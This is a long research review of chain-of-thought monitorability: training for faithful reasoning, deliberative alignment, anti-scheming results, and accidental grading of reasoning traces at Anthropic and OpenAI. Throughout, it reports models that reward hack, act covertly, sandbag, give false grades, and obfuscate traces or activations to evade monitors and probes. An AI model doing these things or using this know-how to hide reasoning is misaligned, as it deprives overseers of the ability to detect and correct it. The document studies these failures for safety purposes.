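| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. Dependence on the trace also rose when the researchers deleted its end instead of inserting a fact, so the models had not merely learned to react to one kind of edit. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point fall on GSM8K exceeds their own error margins. The comparison models had also received extra training on final answers without reasoning, which may have weakened their dependence on the trace and made LIFT look better.

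A model's answer can depend more on its written reasoning without that reasoning being a truer account of how it decides. For example, when asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast dance music, at a funeral, both versions of Qwen3-4B answer yes and give almost the same reasons. Replacing any step left the comparison model's answer unaffected. In the LIFT model, replacing a step with an irrelevant fact made the right answer about 20 times less likely (e³ ≈ 20), so the model had become easier to talk out of something obvious. Swaroop and colleagues themselves warn that training on such scores could make a model look more faithful than it is.

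### Closing the shortcut from prompt to answer

Jia and colleagues took a different approach, aimed at the direct route from prompt to answer. Their models learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the result. What the researchers changed was how the resulting update affected the weights, and they tried four methods:

- An update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while training computes the update.
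- A gradient mask leaves that attention in place, but prevents training from strengthening it.
- The "CoT gradient" method lets only the trace tokens contribute directly to the change in weights.
- FACT disturbs the prompt's hidden states in the direction that most increases the loss, so that relying on them becomes less useful.

For a layer that multiplies its inputs X by weights W and adds b, the CoT gradient method computes

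Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where m is 1 at trace tokens and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The function sg returns W unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The output is the same as usual, and only the trace positions can alter W. A wrong answer still has an effect, because its error signal passes back through attention to the trace.

In the first test, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and the CoT gradient method also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong. Because the model could mention the guess without that mention affecting its answer, the researchers altered the guess either in the prompt or in the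 trace and compared the effects. After ordinary training, the guess in the prompt had more influence on the answer. With the update mask, gradient mask and CoT gradient methods, the guess in the trace had about as much influence or more, so in this test both the way the model decided and its account of the decision changed.

In the second test, a larger Gemma model had to repair faulty programs, and its reward depended only on tests it could see. It learned to store the expected outputs in a lookup table. Whichever method the researchers used, it passed nearly all the visible tests and about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the trace after ordinary training or with the gradient mask. It appeared far more often with the other three methods, which let a monitor see the reward hacking but did not stop it.

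Even so, the disclosure was limited. In the printed examples, the traces cover routine bugs and then include the lookup table. This shows what the program will do, but the traces contain no explanation that the program exploits the tests. A model can also depend on its trace without disclosing everything that influences its answer. In the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues, models needed their traces but left out the influence of the patient's sex.

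The final test is the best evidence that the effect can extend beyond the training task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. Models trained with the ordinary and CoT gradient methods followed these hints about equally often. During ordinary training, the model became less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed, but with the CoT gradient method, it continued to acknowledge hints explicitly at a steady rate.

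The rate of implicit mentions, a looser measure, reached about 90% with the CoT gradient method, but it may overstate the improvement. In the arithmetic test, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. A model that follows a hint gives that number as its answer, so any trace that states the model's answer would count.

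## Training models to reason from written rules

A developer who wants to supervise how a model reasons about requests such as helping somebody hide from the police has to spell out what good reasoning would be, because a program can't check each step as it often can in arithmetic. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that does this with written safety policies. The model learns the text of a policy and practises applying it in its trace before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its early reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

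### The two stages of deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes two stages of training. In the first, the researchers took a reasoning model with no safety training, put the relevant policy into its system prompt and gave it safety-related requests. A second model with access to the policy graded the results, and the researchers kept the best reasoning traces and answers. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so it had to learn to recall the policy by itself.

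For a request x, a trace c and an answer a, fine-tuning of this kind raises

log p(c | x) + log p(a | x, c)

The first term trains the model to write traces that refer to the policy, and the second trains it to give the right answer after such a trace. But the model can raise the second term either by using the trace or by learning directly which requests to refuse. In the second case, it would still write about the policy every time.

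The second stage, reinforcement learning, used scores from the same grader. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that the grader had access to the reasoning traces when choosing fine-tuning examples, but only to requests and final answers during reinforcement learning. This was because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Deliberative alignment therefore combines process supervision, through imitation of the chosen traces, with outcome supervision. In the second stage, a trace that misquoted the policy but still led to a proper refusal would have received full marks.

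In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher for an untraceable way to take payments, "so the cops can't find me", and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its trace, the model decodes the message, turns to the policy, notes that running the website might be legal, and concludes that helping someone evade the police is not allowed. It then refuses. The refusal probably depended on the decoding, because the model could hardly object to a request it hadn't decoded, but it may not have depended on the passage about the policy.

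OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to trick it, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in many ways besides their safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning traces from the effect of the answers.

### The same answers with and without traces

A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on identical answers and give only one of them the traces. An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) did this, though for a different purpose. The paper is about models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow bad behaviour. One remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. The misbehaviour can then return when a prompt contains that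 instruction.

The researchers had Qwen3-32B write responses under such an instruction and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on them. The table shows how often the trained model was misaligned when they put the instruction back.

| Training data | Misaligned |
| --- | --- |
| Responses written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Responses written after reasoning, traces removed | 6.3% |
| The same responses, traces kept | 3.1% |

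The last two rows use the same answers, and keeping the traces halved the rate. But 12.1 points of the 15.3-point improvement from the first row to the last appeared with no reasoning in the training data, presumably because a model that thinks first writes different answers. The effect was also weaker in Qwen3-32B than in DeepSeek-V3.1. If deliberative alignment works the same way, much of its benefit could come from better answers, and a model could get that benefit without using the rules in its trace.

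Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a larger effect from a looser comparison. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas such as the blackmail scenario. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then regenerated the responses with an extra system prompt that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and deleted that prompt before training, much as OpenAI had deleted its policy. The assistant still behaved well in the new responses, but more of them explained the ethics of the choice. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

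The answers differed between the two conditions, so something other than the explanations may have helped. The researchers had also switched the model's thinking off, so the explanations were part of the visible response. The experiment compares actions with and without stated reasons, and is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces.

The researchers also wrote a dataset that did not resemble the blackmail-style tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this data improved behaviour in the tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled them, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Reasons alone were not enough, though. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave,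 misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. Examples of good behaviour are usually compatible with several rules, and the documents seem to influence which rule the model learns from the examples.

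### Rules against covert action

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They measured covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) prints a short form of the written rules, which forbid covert actions and strategic deception. The rules also require the model to assume a violation when in doubt, report violations, and refuse and escalate if it cannot comply.

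Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations that gave the models an incentive to break rules secretly. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that others had built independently. These evaluations had more than 180 environments and covered behaviors including sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. The paper gives the rates of these behaviors before and after training.

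| Model | Covert actions, before | After | Traces that mention being tested, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Some serious failures remained. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the rules, and in others it considered them but acted covertly anyway. In very rare cases, it invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

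Deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI says it measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. It also did not fully understand why deception didn't fall further. One explanation it considered is that the models recognised the other evaluations as tests.

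### Editing thoughts about being tested

Suspicion of a test can change the measured rate even if training has not changed what the model would do when it thinks nobody is checking. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test:

covert rate = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₀

Here c₁ is the rate of covert action when the model suspects a test and c₀ the rate when it does not. If we invent figures of s = 0.2, c₁ = 0.05 and c₀ = 0.15, the overall rate is 13%. If training only made the model suspect a test more often, raising s to 0.9, the overall rate would fall to 6% with c₀ unchanged. But in ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test, it would behave almost as badly as before.

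Apollo describes an experiment in which researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that it would not be deployed if the underperformance came to light. Sometimes o3 seems to have graded honestly only because it inferred that the situation was a test of its alignment. In rare cases, it instead believed a claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and gave a false grade.

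To find out whether thoughts about being tested affect behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning traces and measured covert actions again. Removing the reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding it to traces that had none made them rarer. The thoughts therefore affected o3's behaviour in these runs, whereas deleting the statements about survival from the blackmail traces hardly changed the decision.

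The edits may have changed more than the model's suspicion of being tested, because a sentence saying that this looks like an alignment test also reminds the model that honesty is at issue. That reminder alone might have an effect. Adding a sentence about honesty that doesn't mention testing would separate the two effects. The edits also can't show how much of the fall after training came from suspicion, because that depends on how often the trained model suspects a test.

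If every trace that mentioned testing after the models were trained would otherwise have ended in a covert action, the rates in the table imply that the trained o3 would have acted covertly in at most 4.9% of runs (0.4 + 4.5), still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini the figure would be 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Even on this extreme assumption, written suspicion of testing can explain only part of the improvement. This rough limit doesn't cover suspicion that the models didn't write down, or wrote in words that the researchers didn't count.

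### Thoughts about the grader

The second gap may be large. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied a wider class of thoughts, which they call metagaming, about how a task is scored or who might be watching, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. In o3's traces, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight from outside the scenario, and the researchers found these uses only through extensive manual review.

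Metagaming can look like obedience to anyone who sees only the model's actions. In one trace, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway because "there is no penalty for using code—they can't know?" It then reasoned that someone could inspect the conversation and see the code, and decided to comply.

This habit grew during reinforcement learning on ordinary capabilities, before o3 had any safety training. Explicit remarks about alignment tests rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples in that period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the model at the end of that period with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had since gone through alignment training. The results varied between tests:

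- In a test where the model could falsify a log to hide excessive readings, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

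The log test looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Its behaviour and trace improved together, which is consistent with both explanations. In the deployment test, the alignment training clearly failed to make the model reason from the rules instead of about the consequences for itself.

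### Deciding by the rules or reciting them

OpenAI's anti-scheming models quote their rules in their reasoning traces, and OpenAI credits this reliance on principles for the models' good results in new situations. The models may decide by the rules, in which case quoting a rule helps produce the action. Alternatively, training may have given them a general habit of honesty and, separately, a habit of quoting rules. Models can acquire the second habit alone. Puduppully and colleagues described the traces of their model trained on swapped mathematics solutions as "pure ritual".

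The fall in covert actions shows that the models did not just recite the rules while behaving as before, but both readings predict that fall, and both allow it to carry over to unfamiliar situations. The cases where a model still acts covertly are more informative. Quoting the rules was not enough to control the action if the model had discussed them first, whereas consulting them might have prevented it if the model never mentioned them. Comparing how often covert action follows reasoning that mentions the rules and reasoning that doesn't would be a start, although a model might skip the rules mainly when it was already inclined to break them.

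Experiments on refusal offer some support for the first reading. *Beyond a Single Direction* used activation steering to push a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output away from refusing. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original trace was kept and 70% when it was removed. When the model rewrote its trace under steering, 94% reversed, and the rewritten trace preserved 48% of that effect after the steering stopped. The text of a trace can thus maintain or undo a refusal. But this model had not learned a written policy through OpenAI's method, so the result doesn't show whether quoting a rule in the trace has the same effect.

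Kutasov and colleagues similarly examined whether models trained on documents about Claude's constitution act on it or only memorise it. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models also differed in how much text they had trained on, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. A gap also persisted between the answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can describe Claude's values but reports different ones as its own has learned Claude's values at least partly as facts about someone else.

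The most direct test would be to edit the trace of a trained model, as in the experiments that edited thoughts about testing. Researchers could delete the quoted rule, or replace it with one that permits the action, and let the model continue. If covert actions increased, the rule had been affecting the model's decisions. Researchers could also add an arbitrary provision to the policy, one that a general habit of honesty wouldn't produce, and check whether the model followed it in new cases. The experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues comes closest to this, because changing the written specification changed what the models learned from the same examples.

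Even a model that decides by its rules may keep other aims. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes knowing the rules from following them as their writers intended. He argues that deliberation helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes, but would only make a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. Apollo and OpenAI tested a version of this worry by training o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor called GPT-5, which made it more prone to covert actions of all kinds. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the goal, a better result than thezvi's argument would suggest, but further probing still found cases where the model broke its principles to pursue it. The researchers did not try to make the model resist the training, as a capable schemer might.

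*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) likewise attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model they started from. Later training can also weaken the rules' effect. When the researchers gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini (without the hidden goal) more training on skills such as programming, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also began to treat its principles slightly more as suggestions.

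## Penalising unwanted thoughts during training

In the second stage of deliberative alignment, OpenAI hid reasoning traces from the grader. It published experimental evidence for this precaution in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025). When a monitor (usually a second language model) reads the trace during training and lowers the reward for unwanted reasoning, the model can stop mentioning the misbehaviour but continue it. Researchers call the result an obfuscated trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite evidence that models can also obfuscate their reasoning on tasks outside the training.

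*CoT Monitoring* therefore suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", losing whatever they would gain from putting strong pressure on traces so that the traces stay worth reading. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid such pressure, though both have accidentally graded traces.

### Which rewards do the damage

Some rewards for the text of a trace are harmless. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, split the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the trace, and ask whether one honest trace could earn both. They call a reward for writing in capital letters orthogonal, because the model can still state its plan in capitals. A reward for sound steps, as in the mathematics experiments, is aligned with the output reward, since better steps lead to better answers. A penalty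 for mentioning cheating is in conflict with the output reward if cheating earns that reward, because no trace can then describe the work accurately and also avoid the penalty.

The researchers trained models with each kind of reward on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and writing code with a backdoor. Monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing, fell under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation.

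Part of this result follows from the definitions. If a model earns two conflicting rewards at once, its trace can't be describing what it did. The experiments show that models do sometimes earn both, and that orthogonal rewards did no damage, although they could have. To use the scheme before training, a developer also has to know what kind of computation will earn the output reward. Developers usually don't know this in cases of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

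### How feedback on answers reaches the trace

Hiding the trace from the grader seems to avoid the problem, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, shows that feedback on answers can change traces as well. The researchers call this feedback spillover and give two causes, both of which are visible in the update that reinforcement learning makes. In its simplest form, after the model has written a trace c and an answer a, the weights change in proportion to

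R(a) × [ Σᵢ ∇log p(cᵢ | earlier tokens) + Σⱼ ∇log p(aⱼ | earlier tokens) ]

Each ∇log p is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. The first sum runs over the tokens of the trace and the second over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the reward is R(a) = T(a) − P(a), where T rewards success at the task and P penalises an answer that mentions cheating. P depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both sums.

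Suppose two traces always lead to success, so T is always 1, and the penalty for mentioning the cheat in the answer is 1. The answer mentions the cheat 80% of the time after a trace that discusses it, and 10% of the time after a trace that doesn't. The average rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, so training makes the second trace more common, even though no grader has read either trace. The paper calls this conditional spillover, because the answer is conditioned on the trace.

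The other cause, parametric spillover, would remain even if the first sum were zero. The second sum changes the weights so that answers look safer, and the same weights produce the trace. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may therefore learn to avoid it everywhere, including in the trace.

Each cause has its own remedy. For the shared weights, the researchers let one model write the trace and another write the answer, a method they call mind and face. Feedback on the answer's wording then changes only the second model. For conditional spillover they use reward targeting, which removes the penalty from the trace's part of the update:

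T(a) × Σᵢ ∇log p(cᵢ | earlier tokens) + [T(a) − P(a)] × Σⱼ ∇log p(aⱼ | earlier tokens)

Task success still shapes the trace during training, but the answer's appearance no longer does. Neither remedy addresses both causes, so the researchers also combined the two remedies.

*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, the researchers' own summary, describes tests in three environments, with ten runs for each result. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle using a computer terminal, and the only reliable way to get the answer was to read it in the script that checked answers. The researchers penalised answers that mentioned the script, using either a word match or a language model judge to detect mentions. Under both penalties, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its traces mentioned reading the script less often. Combining the two remedies removed this effect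 completely and kept the training reward high.

In the second environment, Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. The researchers had chosen the "correct" option at random, so the model could score well only by using the hint. After training that penalised answers for mentioning the hint, the model still used it but mentioned it much less in its traces. Here, each remedy alone kept the model mentioning the hint in its traces but lowered the training reward, and using both left the reward close to zero.

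In the third environment, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied to answers containing the expanded derivative. The expanded form then disappeared from the traces too. A reader pointed out that writing the expanded form was itself the "bad behaviour", so if it was absent from the trace, the behaviour had stopped. The researchers agreed, and now describe the case as a large change in the kind of reasoning the model does rather than as obfuscation. With both remedies, most of the expanded derivatives came back.

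According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. In the researchers' summary, this holds in two of the three settings. One of them is the polynomial task, so the terminal puzzle is the only evidence that the remedies prevent obfuscation without reducing task performance.

An earlier note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025), found spillover with single words. Penalising "detector" in answers could also remove it from the traces, even though the puzzle was about a detector. A monitor loses little when a harmless word disappears, so this shows how far feedback on answers can affect the traces more than it shows a loss of oversight. Splitting the model in two preserved the word in only some runs, as would be expected, since the split doesn't remove conditional spillover.

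In all these cases the model didn't need the reasoning it left out, because reading an answer from a script or a hint takes little thought. The researchers say their results are compatible with earlier findings that obfuscation is rare when a task can't be done without written reasoning.

A flawed task reward can have a similar effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on such rewards and scored a monitor by g-mean², which multiplies the share of hacks it catches by the share of honest runs it clears. A coin flip would score about 0.25. On one version of the measure, the monitor scored no higher than 0.31 on any combination of model and task, mostly because it missed hacks. It did better when the trace contained a draft of the final solution that it could check.

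### What the hidden states still contain

If training removes the misbehaviour from the trace but not from the model, the hidden states might still reveal it. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) tested this in openly available models trained with a joint reward for completing the task and satisfying a trace monitor. One environment used MBPP, a set of short programming problems with honest solutions. In the other, Largest Island, a model could earn the reward only by hacking. After the models had learned to evade the monitor, linear probes on the hidden states at trace tokens still caught most of the hacks.

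Recall alone is weak evidence, because a probe that flagged every run would catch every hack. The problem is worst in Largest Island, where every rewarded run is a hack and there are few honest successes for comparison. As in the tool-call experiments, a probe may also be responding to the wording of the text, so a text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison than an untrained monitor.

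*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that revealed the behaviour lowered the AUROC of probes by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. It also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. For deliberate underperformance, the AUROC on these models was 0.51, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.89 for probes that had access to the revealing text. For biased answers, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. Probes may therefore be much less effective when a model doesn't put its behaviour into words, which is when a developer would turn to them.

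*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* also reports that hacking made the hidden states at the trace diverge from those at the answer. These models may have settled on the hack while writing the answer, with the trace no longer contributing. Editing the obfuscated traces would test this. If honest-looking reasoning no longer affects the code, the hack should remain when that reasoning is replaced with other honest-looking reasoning.

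### Training against a probe

A developer could also put the probe into the reward, and penalise the model when its hidden states look deceptive. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, tried this in a programming environment where models learn by themselves to hardcode the expected test results. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model stays honest and does not pass off a hack as a real solution.
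- The model still writes deceptive text, but its hidden states have changed so that the probe no longer responds. They call this obfuscated activations.
- The model writes different deceptive text, on which the probe does not respond. They call this an obfuscated policy.

Hidden states did change enough to escape the probe, but this happened with or without the penalty, because a model's internal representations generally drift during reinforcement learning. The penalty encouraged only the change in text. Taufeeque and colleagues show mathematically that this is to be expected from policy-gradient methods, which include the update above.

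The reason is easiest to see by writing out the full gradient. Let r be the task reward for a text y, s the probe's score and λ the size of the penalty. The average of r − λs depends on the weights in two ways, since the weights determine which texts the model writes and also what its hidden states are for a given text. Its gradient is

E[(r − λs) ∇log p(y)] − λE[∇s]

The first term makes texts with a low probe score more likely. The second would alter the hidden states while the text stayed the same. Policy-gradient training treats the reward as a plain number and uses only the first term, so the update doesn't directly optimise the hidden states behind a given text, though they can still change as a side effect.

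A large enough penalty could produce honest models if the researchers also applied strong KL regularisation, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. An invented example suggests why the two work together. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the probe never responds to honest attempts. If the probe detects 90% of hacks, any penalty above 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 gives honest attempts the higher expected reward. If the model drifts and detection falls to 30%, the penalty has to exceed 1.33. KL regularisation limits this drift and keeps the probe accurate, so a smaller penalty is enough.

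*hacktrace* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which a probe penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking. This is more encouraging than a low probe score alone, because it concerns what the model did. Training against a probe can therefore change the model's decision, but a developer who sees only the probe's score fall can't tell honesty from either kind of obfuscation. Someone has to check the behaviour independently, for example with tests that the model never sees.

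### Restoring the account

Anwar and colleagues asked whether further training could repair obfuscated traces. They used no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. Instead they rewarded traces for being informative about the answer. For each prompt x the model writes n traces with answers, and the reward for a trace c with answer a is

reward = (1/|a|) × [ log p(a | x, c) − log( (1/n) Σₖ p(a | x, cₖ) ) ]

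where |a| is the length of the answer and cₖ runs over all n traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the part in brackets is ln(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the trace would add nothing to what the prompt already implied. This estimates the mutual information I(A; C | P) between answer and trace once the prompt is known.

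A model might raise this score by learning a private code between traces and answers. To discourage this, the researchers penalised the model for changing how it answers after a given trace. They applied the reward only to the trace tokens and the penalty only to the answer tokens. They also limited the reward for traces that were already informative, so that training focused on the least informative ones.

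Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two models with obfuscated traces. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model trained to pass visible programming tests while satisfying a monitor. The other was GPT-OSS 120B playing a customer-support agent that denied known product defects. Its training followed *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation* (Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, 2026), where fine-tuning models on documents about a monitor was enough to produce obfuscated traces. As a control, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the models just for writing longer traces.

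| Measure | Obfuscating model | After recovery training | After rewarding length only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that hacked the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that were correct | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Defects that the agent denied | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

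(The low rate of denial in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because that model refused to answer in 67.1% of cases.)

Anwar and colleagues call a change "revelation" when the trace starts to expose behaviour that has stayed the same, and "replacement" when both the trace and the behaviour change. In the programming test, most of the improvement was replacement. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, and between 55% and 86% of that fall came from the model hacking less, depending on which change is counted first. The model replaced some of the hacks with incorrect programs. The share of programs that neither hacked nor passed rose from 2.5% to about 25%, presumably because those programs failed even the visible tests.

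To find out how the behaviour had changed, the researchers gave each model the other's reasoning traces. The old model already tended to write correct code after a trace like the new model's, and the way the new model turned a given trace into code had hardly changed. The traces therefore affected the code, and training the model to write different traces changed what it decided to do.

Training also exposed some hacks that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The hacks that the monitor caught rose from about 1.2% of all programs to 9.9%. Removing hidden hacks could raise the catch rate, but it couldn't produce new visible ones.

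The same calculation gives a different result for the customer-support agent. The monitor caught denials in about 22% of cases with a defect before the recovery training (0.556 × 0.395) and about 23% after it (0.245 × 0.931). Undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to 2%. Anwar and colleagues consider the higher catch rate consistent with revelation, but it is equally consistent with the agent having stopped making hidden denials while continuing to make the open ones. The agent's behaviour clearly changed in this test, but there is only weak evidence that it became more open about the denials it still made.

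In a third test, training had rewarded GPT-OSS 120B for brevity, which made its traces less informative. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. Simply rewarding longer traces worked about as well in this test.

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models that nobody had deliberately degraded. When a small DeepSeek model was given harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting an unsafe answer from part of a trace rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, and unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. On safety tests of this kind, though, the traces had no more causal influence on the answers than before. They predicted the answers better because they contained fewer plans to comply that the model then didn't carry out. The paper also reports that training made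 consequential reasoning more common, but the evidence is weak. On one set of ethical questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, with overlapping 95% intervals of 8–22% and 11–26%.

Nobody has yet shown how long such repairs last. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist after further training, or if a model tried to evade the monitor.

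### Controlling a trace on request

A penalty can shape only what a model can vary, so it matters how much control models have over their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often continued to break the instruction after noting in the trace that they were doing so.

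Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics, but OpenAI's later study of the whole training process found that reinforcement learning can also increase control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

The headline result was out of date within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on traces of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra correctly solved a physics problem while reasoning in alternating upper and lower case, as instructed. AISI's tests of whether models can leave out specified content support the same conclusion.

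Following an instruction about capital letters is very different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI describes these tests as a proxy. They do seem to measure something relevant, since Haskins and colleagues found that models with more control over their traces also obfuscated more after the training on documents about a monitor (r = 0.80 across eight models).

Astra's traces were also less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. Most of the gap came from shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer ones. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra couldn't complete a task without written working, the working still appeared in the trace.

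## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, Korbak and Carroll published OpenAI's tests of how well models control their reasoning traces and restated the company's commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the traces of its leading models. OpenAI released its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) the same month, and later found that it had broken the commitment while training that model. Anthropic has a similar policy and has broken it several times. Researchers had mostly studied this kind of pressure in small experiments, but the two companies accidentally applied it to some of the most capable models in the world.

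### What the graders could see

The first known case involved Claude Opus 4, from 2025. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, Anthropic seems to have had unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning traces away from graders. Redwood credits Anthropic and the evaluation group METR with clearing this up.

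In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, saying it had still not trained on the trace. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had let traces affect the reward signal in a tiny share of training episodes. Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in April 2026, in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability.

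| Disclosed | Model | Share of training episodes | Tasks affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Not given |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Requests for long reports on misuse-related topics, mostly late in training |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, some science and mathematics |
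| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Not given |
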